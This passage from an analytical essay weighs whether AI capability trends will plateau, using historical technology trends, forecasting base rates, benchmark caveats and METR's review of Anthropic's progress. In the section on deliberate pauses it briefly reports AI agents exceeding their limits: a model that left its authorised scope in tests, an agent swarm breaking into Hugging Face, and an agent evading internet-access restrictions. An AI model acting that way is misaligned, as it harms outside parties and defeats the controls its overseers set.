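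He also uses "median" and "average" interchangeably, but they differ here. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) analyzes the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *b* is (*a*/*b*)ᶜ. Gott's rule is the case where c is 1. The median remaining life then equals the current age, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. For the average to equal the current age, c has to be 2, and the chance of a seven-year-old trend ending within two years rises to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

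Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach some worrying level. That seems fair, but by his rule, the trend has only an even chance of lasting until 2033, so a forecast that depends on it lasting that long also requires an argument.

### Plateaus that didn't come

Astral Codex Ten cites solar power as one example of a trend that forecasters repeatedly said would level off. In 2009, the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and for years afterwards the agency kept expecting new installations to level off.

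In another example, United Nations demographers projected in 2015 that South Korea's birth rate would recover slowly from about 1.25 children per woman. The rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly, so the decline may now have ended, years after the UN expected it to. The first item on Alexander's list is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons.

Extrapolating past growth also failed for solar power, though. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated that if past growth continued, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a much smaller share of its energy. An optimistic IEA scenario from the same period had solar panels reaching 16% of electricity in 2050, which now looks much too late. Actual growth fell between these two projections, staying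 fast but dropping below the pre-2015 rate of 40% or more a year.

### Trends that did stop

The speed record for jet aircraft rose from 975 km/h in 1945 to 3,530 km/h in July 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane set a record that still stands 50 years later. Faster flight was physically possible, as the rocket-powered X-15 had already exceeded 7,200 km/h in 1967. But faster jets would have been very expensive, and few customers wanted them.

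Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, work only below a certain temperature. The highest known such temperature was 4 kelvin in 1911 and 23 kelvin in 1973. Between 1986 and 1988, a new family of ceramics raised it to about 125 kelvin. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), the record then plateaued for 27 years. Someone extending the 1986–1988 trend would have expected superconductors to work at room temperature by the early 1990s.

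Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes per second, is the closest parallel to AI because chips kept improving in other ways after clock speed stalled. The clock speeds of Intel's chips rose from 0.74 megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate they would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest chip that year ran at about 6 gigahertz.

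The cause was heat. The power that a circuit uses in switching is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed what happens when engineers make every part of a transistor 30% smaller. They can also cut the voltage by 30% and raise the clock speed by about 40%. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

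By about 2004, engineers could hardly lower the voltage more, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a fixed voltage, making transistors smaller and faster by the same amounts as before leaves the power each one uses unchanged. Twice as many fit into each square millimetre, so each square millimetre gives off twice the heat.

Engineers foresaw the problem but expected it later than it came. Dennard's paper had noted that leakage wouldn't shrink along with everything else. In 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that on current trends a chip would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Yet Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz. In October 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version, and it turned to chips with several processors working in parallel. From then on, software that could do only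 one thing at a time sped up much more slowly, while work that programmers could divide among thousands of processors, such as training neural networks, kept getting faster.

### How common plateaus are, and how far forecasts miss

Individual cases can support either side, so systematic collections are more useful. AI Impacts, a research group, examined eleven long records, including bridge spans, land speed and the fuel efficiency of tractors. They contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. Some plateaus followed very rapid growth. From 1960 to 1976, lasers made the brightest artificial light ten billion times as intense, but its intensity then did not increase for 19 years.

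If AI trends last as long as these and are equally likely to end in any year, an average length of 20 years means a 5% chance of ending each year, or about 10% over two years, which is less than half of Alexander's figure. However, AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye. Several of the records also come from its earlier search for sudden jumps in technology, so they are probably more uneven than most.

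Farmer and Lafond tested how well people could have forecast technology costs by extending past trends. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each possible year in the past, they took the average rate of change over the previous five years and extended it by up to 20 years. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts had no clear bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

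They also derived a formula for the size of the errors, in which each year's surprise shifts all later costs, so errors build up over time. Applied to each technology's full record, it gives these typical errors (one standard deviation) for a ten-year forecast:

| Technology | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 4.5 |
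| Solar modules | 2.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 7 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 90-fold | 6-fold | 4 |
| Transistors | 150-fold | 3-fold | 2 |

Solar modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. The forecast for 2023 was 30 cents, with about a two-thirds chance that the price would be between 15 and 62 cents. Forecast errors tend to be larger for fast-moving technologies, but a threefold error matters little when the forecast is for a 150-fold fall in price.

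The test makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each one's complete cost record, while a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which costs would keep falling. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They also studied only costs, and a product can get cheaper for decades without being able to do anything new.

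Another problem is that growth in the effort behind these trends rarely slowed. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts that extrapolate costs over time with forecasts from Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative production doubles. The two methods were almost equally accurate across 62 technologies. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their errors also tend to be in the same direction and of similar size. Production had mostly grown exponentially, so time and effort rose together. We can therefore learn little from these records about what happens to a trend when its inputs grow more slowly, as AI's may after 2027.

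### Earlier claims that AI had stalled

Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022) that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He cited studies in which models larger than GPT-3 made little progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Given a story about someone drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." In a contest at the dungeon game *NetHack*, a program built on symbolic rules had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

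This was wrong as a forecast of the next few years. GPT-4 came out a year later, and METR's time horizon has since risen from 4 minutes for that model to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Reasoning, which Marcus had listed among the faltering abilities, improved especially fast. But he was right that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, that a lower loss doesn't guarantee understanding, and that unreliability would be hard to remove.

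Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. The essay also makes that claim, but no trend so far can refute it, because it is about where scaling will eventually lead. People could check only the claim about diminishing returns.

The reports of late 2024 are better supported. The Obsolete Newsletter describes two of them. Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to developers that July, which fits the reports. But they don't show that the scaling law had failed. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, so a model can disappoint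 and still perform as the law predicts.

The newsletter concluded that pretraining was levelling off, not deep learning as a whole, and that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, might offer a way around this. It quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But the newsletter doubted that so much thinking would be affordable, and it expected slower progress than in the years since AlexNet, whereas progress actually sped up.

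In 2024, the gains from larger pretraining runs slowed, but the best available models improved faster. One explanation AI Impacts gives for plateaus is that engineers refine a basic design until few improvements remain, and progress stops until someone introduces a new design. AI capabilities did not pause in this way because OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, which used a new method, two months before the reports of a plateau.

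In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) thought the reports confirmed his essay and doubted that longer reasoning would be enough. He pointed out that companies were demonstrating it mainly on mathematics and code, where they can generate large amounts of checked data. That objection is still partly persuasive, since progress is much harder to establish on work that needs judgement. He also expected a major correction in the industry, "possibly soon", but investment kept rising towards $1 trillion a year.

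Optimistic predictions have also been wrong. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 it hadn't replaced a single radiologist. In 2024, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. So the fact that earlier predictions of a stall were wrong is no reason to believe forecasts of the fastest progress.

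### When part of the mechanism is known

Researchers know a good deal about what drives AI progress, so a rule that uses only the trend's age may seem worthless. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects more generally that Gott's argument holds for someone who doesn't know how old a thing is. Once they know its age, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last, and Gott's formula is appropriate only if there is no identifiable time scale.

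Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who hadn't won the World Series since 1917 when Gott applied his rule to them in 1996. His rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming instead that 30 teams had equal chances every year gives 26%. The White Sox won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but the second estimate uses relevant knowledge that the first leaves out.

AI has identifiable time scales. Training runs can't usefully get much longer after about 2027, and spending can't keep growing at its present rate for many more years. A forecaster should take those limits into account whether the trend began in 2012 or 2019. Alexander would probably agree, since he offers his rule only as a default for people who reject such models.

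But forecasters who partly understood a mechanism have often done badly. Intel knew what would stop clock speeds from rising and still planned for 10 gigahertz. For years, a straight line would have been more accurate than the detailed models the IEA and the UN used. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts for several decades underestimated American nuclear power costs by about a factor of three. A model deserves more trust once it has made successful forecasts, and nobody can properly test Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown until compute growth slows.

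A forecaster can use both kinds of evidence. Suppose she sees a 30% chance that scarcer compute will bend the trend within two years, and adds the 10% base rate from AI Impacts' records for causes she hasn't thought of. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. This double-counts some risks, because shortages of money or effort probably caused some of the historical plateaus too. The base rate matters more to someone who sees only a 5% risk from compute, because it roughly triples their estimate to about 15%.

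## What else can bend a line or keep it straight

A forecaster who fixes a curve in advance and finds two years later that progress has slowed still doesn't know why. Scarce chips, a test with little room left for higher scores, or a deliberate pause could bend the line just as a fundamental limit would. A straight line is also ambiguous, because companies can keep a score rising by training for the test or by switching to a new method when the old one stops producing gains.

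### Inputs, tests and harnesses

Compute growth will likely slow after 2027, so a shortage of inputs is the first explanation to rule out when a trend bends. A forecaster can check by plotting scores against compute instead of the date. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year while training compute has grown fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, so each doubling has come with about 6 points. Suppose the index slows to 7 points a year. If compute now doubles only 1.2 times a year, each doubling still comes with about 6 points, and the shortage explains the bend, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If compute is still growing fivefold a year, each doubling comes with only about 3 points, and something else has changed.

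This calculation attributes gains to compute even though they partly came from better algorithms, so the forecaster also needs to know how much compute and labour went into research. Companies rarely publish either. Todd looked at an indirect sign, the price of renting chips, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. But a production problem at a chip factory would also push prices up.

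Unusually heavy spending can bend a line upwards for a while, as Todd suspected happened with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models, Capybara, that is larger than Anthropic's Opus tier. If size explains Mythos's high scores, progress should slow again once Anthropic's training compute returns to its usual trend.

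A test is saturated when the best models have nearly mastered it, so it can no longer measure improvement. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate by August, which made the company less sure how much AI was speeding up its research. Scores can also level off below 100% when the answer key contains errors. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

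Testing models on harder tasks from the same field will show whether the old test is saturated. If three successive models score 96%, 97% and 97% on the old test but 20%, 35% and 50% on the harder one, they were still improving. If they score about the same as each other on the harder test too, progress has probably stalled.

The harness matters too, as GPT-6 Astra showed when its ARC-AGI-3 score went from 62.7% to 99.9% with different software around the same weights. A change of harness between two models can therefore look like progress. Keeping an old one can look like a stall if newer models depend on features it lacks. To separate the effects, researchers can run both models with both harnesses, as in this invented example:

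| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 55% |
| Newer model | 45% | 60% |

A chart comparing the older model in the old harness with the newer model in the new one would show a 20-point gain, but only 5 of those points come from the model. Researchers have to do these runs promptly, because companies withdraw old models.

### Lines that stay straight for the wrong reason

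Companies concentrate their training on skills that customers want and benchmarks measure. This may be why progress sped up on most of Epoch AI's measures but not on WeirdML V2. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may also optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its own index scores above Epoch AI's independent ones.

An outside group can check for this by writing new tasks of the same kind and keeping them secret until the models have finished training. If a new model gains 15 points on the familiar tasks and only 4 on equally hard new ones, most of the gain came from preparation for the test. A model that has practised on thousands of tax returns is still useful to an accountant, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would do an unfamiliar job.

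dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that the index itself tends to produce straight lines. Researchers write new benchmarks when models master the old ones, and companies then train for the new ones. The index may partly reflect how fast this cycle turns. One precaution would be to write tasks at many levels of difficulty at once and release the harder ones only when models need them.

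A straight line can also hide a method that is running out. Suppose an older method contributes less each year while a newer one contributes more:

| Year | Points from the older method | Points from the newer method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Anyone who sees only the total will expect 14 points in year 5, but the older method can add almost no further improvement. Whether the line stays straight now depends on the newer method, and later perhaps on one that nobody has invented yet. The change Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived is a real example.

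Researchers can look for such a handover by testing new models with the newer method switched off, for example by making a reasoning model answer immediately. A weak result doesn't prove that the older method is exhausted, because the company may have stopped training its models to answer that way. If the older method is exhausted, its critics were right about that method, but they were right about the whole paradigm only if they had said beforehand that the newer method would fall outside it.

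### Withheld models and deliberate pauses

Public charts show only the models companies release, which may lag behind what they have built. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. If GPT-6.1 was more capable than GPT-6, public charts that autumn understated what OpenAI could build. Such a gap can be temporary, as GPT-6.2 Astra was near the top of Epoch AI's index by November.

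A better chart would include unreleased models and date each one by when its training ended. Companies would have to share that data, at least with an outside evaluator. These changes may make little difference to the chart. dprkay notes that two of Anthropic's unreleased models score only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate.

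Pauses in training change when models appear. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, after a swarm of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It paused training of its top models again in September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access. Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also halted external tests of its models' hacking skills, which leaves a gap in the data whether or not the models changed.

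A two-week pause sets back an index that rises 14 points a year by about half a point, far too little to notice. A six-month pause would set it back 7 points, and for a while the chart would look like a plateau. Afterwards the line should return to its old slope, or a steeper one if researchers kept having ideas during the pause. A fundamental limit would keep the slope low even after work resumed. The pauses also affected different companies at different times, so a bend that appeared at every company at once would need another explanation.

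Amodei's proposal is harder to account for. If the leading companies agreed to slow down for several years, the line would bend for as long as the agreement held. A forecaster would then have to go back to measuring progress per doubling of compute. Even that rate could fall if companies moved researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has gone furthest in separating these causes with a company's own data. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and it published the results on 5 November. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, they received:

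- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency
- numbers of staff, and which advances Anthropic credited to whom
- the results of internal surveys and about 15 interviews

METR estimates that Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. The estimate is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae.

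As Mowshowitz argued, these models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope, but they are consistent with a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay redrew METR's chart this way and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Applying that ratio to an old slope of about 15.5 points a year gives 25 points a year instead of 29. The two projections would take more than a year to differ by 5 points, so the next few models may not show which is right.

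METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It had Anthropic's compute figures and estimated how much of the change came from compute, data and algorithms, according to its post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Compute may still account for much of Anthropic's progress, but compute growth at an unchanged rate wouldn't explain why that progress sped up. Readers can't check the calculation because the figures aren't public.

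METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, mostly through researchers using models as assistants, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

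Some of the evidence for AI's share is poor. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

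Factors other than AI could also explain the faster pace. METR's report quotes 11 researchers, and dprkay points out that two of them credited hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. Another researcher favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team members also disagreed with each other, though most of those on the project settled on an estimate of about twice the old pace.

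Outsiders can judge little of this for themselves, because most of the strongest evidence is redacted from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That is a serious reason, but the secrecy also protects a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

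Companies' summaries have been less informative than their data. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. One of its indicators was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 5 November, McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. That analysis would be most useful if it showed how training compute had grown, even with the units removed.

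METR's figure could be too low as well as too high. METR's summary mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further and that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. METR also found no clear evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

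It seems fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic's models have been improving faster at well-specified tasks. How much AI contributed to that speedup is much less certain. We can't infer much from this about physical skill or jobs that take months to learn, because the index doesn't measure them.

### How much a straight year should change anyone's mind

Evidence favours one view over another only if the two views gave it different probabilities beforehand. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

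odds after = odds before × (probability if there is a limit / probability if there isn't)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives even odds that deep learning faces a fundamental limit on physical intelligence. She then considers what the next year might bring in two fields:

| Observation | Probability if there is a limit | Probability if there isn't | Her belief in a limit afterwards |
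|---|---|---|---|
| Coding stays on its trend | 80% | 85% | 48% |
| Coding falls below its trend | 20% | 15% | 57% |
| Robots improve steadily on unfamiliar tasks | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Robots don't improve steadily on them | 85% | 40% | 68% |

Another good year for coding lowers her probability of a limit from 50% to 48%. The change is small because people who think robots need a different method mostly expect coding to keep improving too. A good year on unfamiliar robot tasks lowers her probability from 50% to 20%, because she thought such a year was four times as likely without a limit as with one. It would take about 23 good years of coding to lower it that much, even if each year were independent evidence.

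Rival causes weaken the evidence by bringing its probability with a limit closer to its probability without one. If robotics companies had practised on the test's tasks, scores would be fairly likely to rise even with a limit. If that probability were 40% instead of 15%, a rise would leave her belief in a limit at 40% instead of 20%. If investment in robotics had collapsed, a year without progress might have a probability of 95% with a limit and 85% without one, and it would raise her belief only to 53%.

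### Observations that would help to decide

For each missing ability, some observations would be much more likely under one view than the other:

| Ability | Would count for a fundamental limit | Would count against one | Existing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from little data | Networks with a child's share of words, pictures and practice keep failing to learn adult skills quickly, despite ample compute and many serious attempts | One such network learns to drive safely after about 30 hours of practice | BabyLM for language, ARC-AGI-3 for short unfamiliar games |
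| Learning on the job | Agents stop improving after a few weeks, or lose old skills, with every known way of updating weights or keeping notes, while people in the same job continue to improve | An agent improves for six months in a job where little is written down, and keeps its old skills | The gain on Continual Learning Bench, over short sequences of tasks |
| Physical skill | Errors on unfamiliar tasks stop falling as companies add varied data, although people can do the tasks by controlling the same robots | Independent tests in ordinary homes show errors continuing to fall, including on fine finger work | The BEHAVIOR Challenge for simulated housework, crash rates for driverless cars |

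The observations in the second column are failures, so they are strong evidence of a limit only if money, compute and data were plentiful. Even then, they wouldn't prove a limit in principle. A success is easier to interpret, since a single network that learned to drive from a child's experience would show that it can be done.

Existing measures cover only part of what the table requires. BabyLM doesn't test adult skills such as driving, Continual Learning Bench covers far less than six months of work, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge takes place in simulation. Physical skill may be the easiest of these gaps to close. An outside laboratory could set new household tasks every year, keep them secret until the day of the test, and have people attempt them by operating the robots remotely before the robots try alone.
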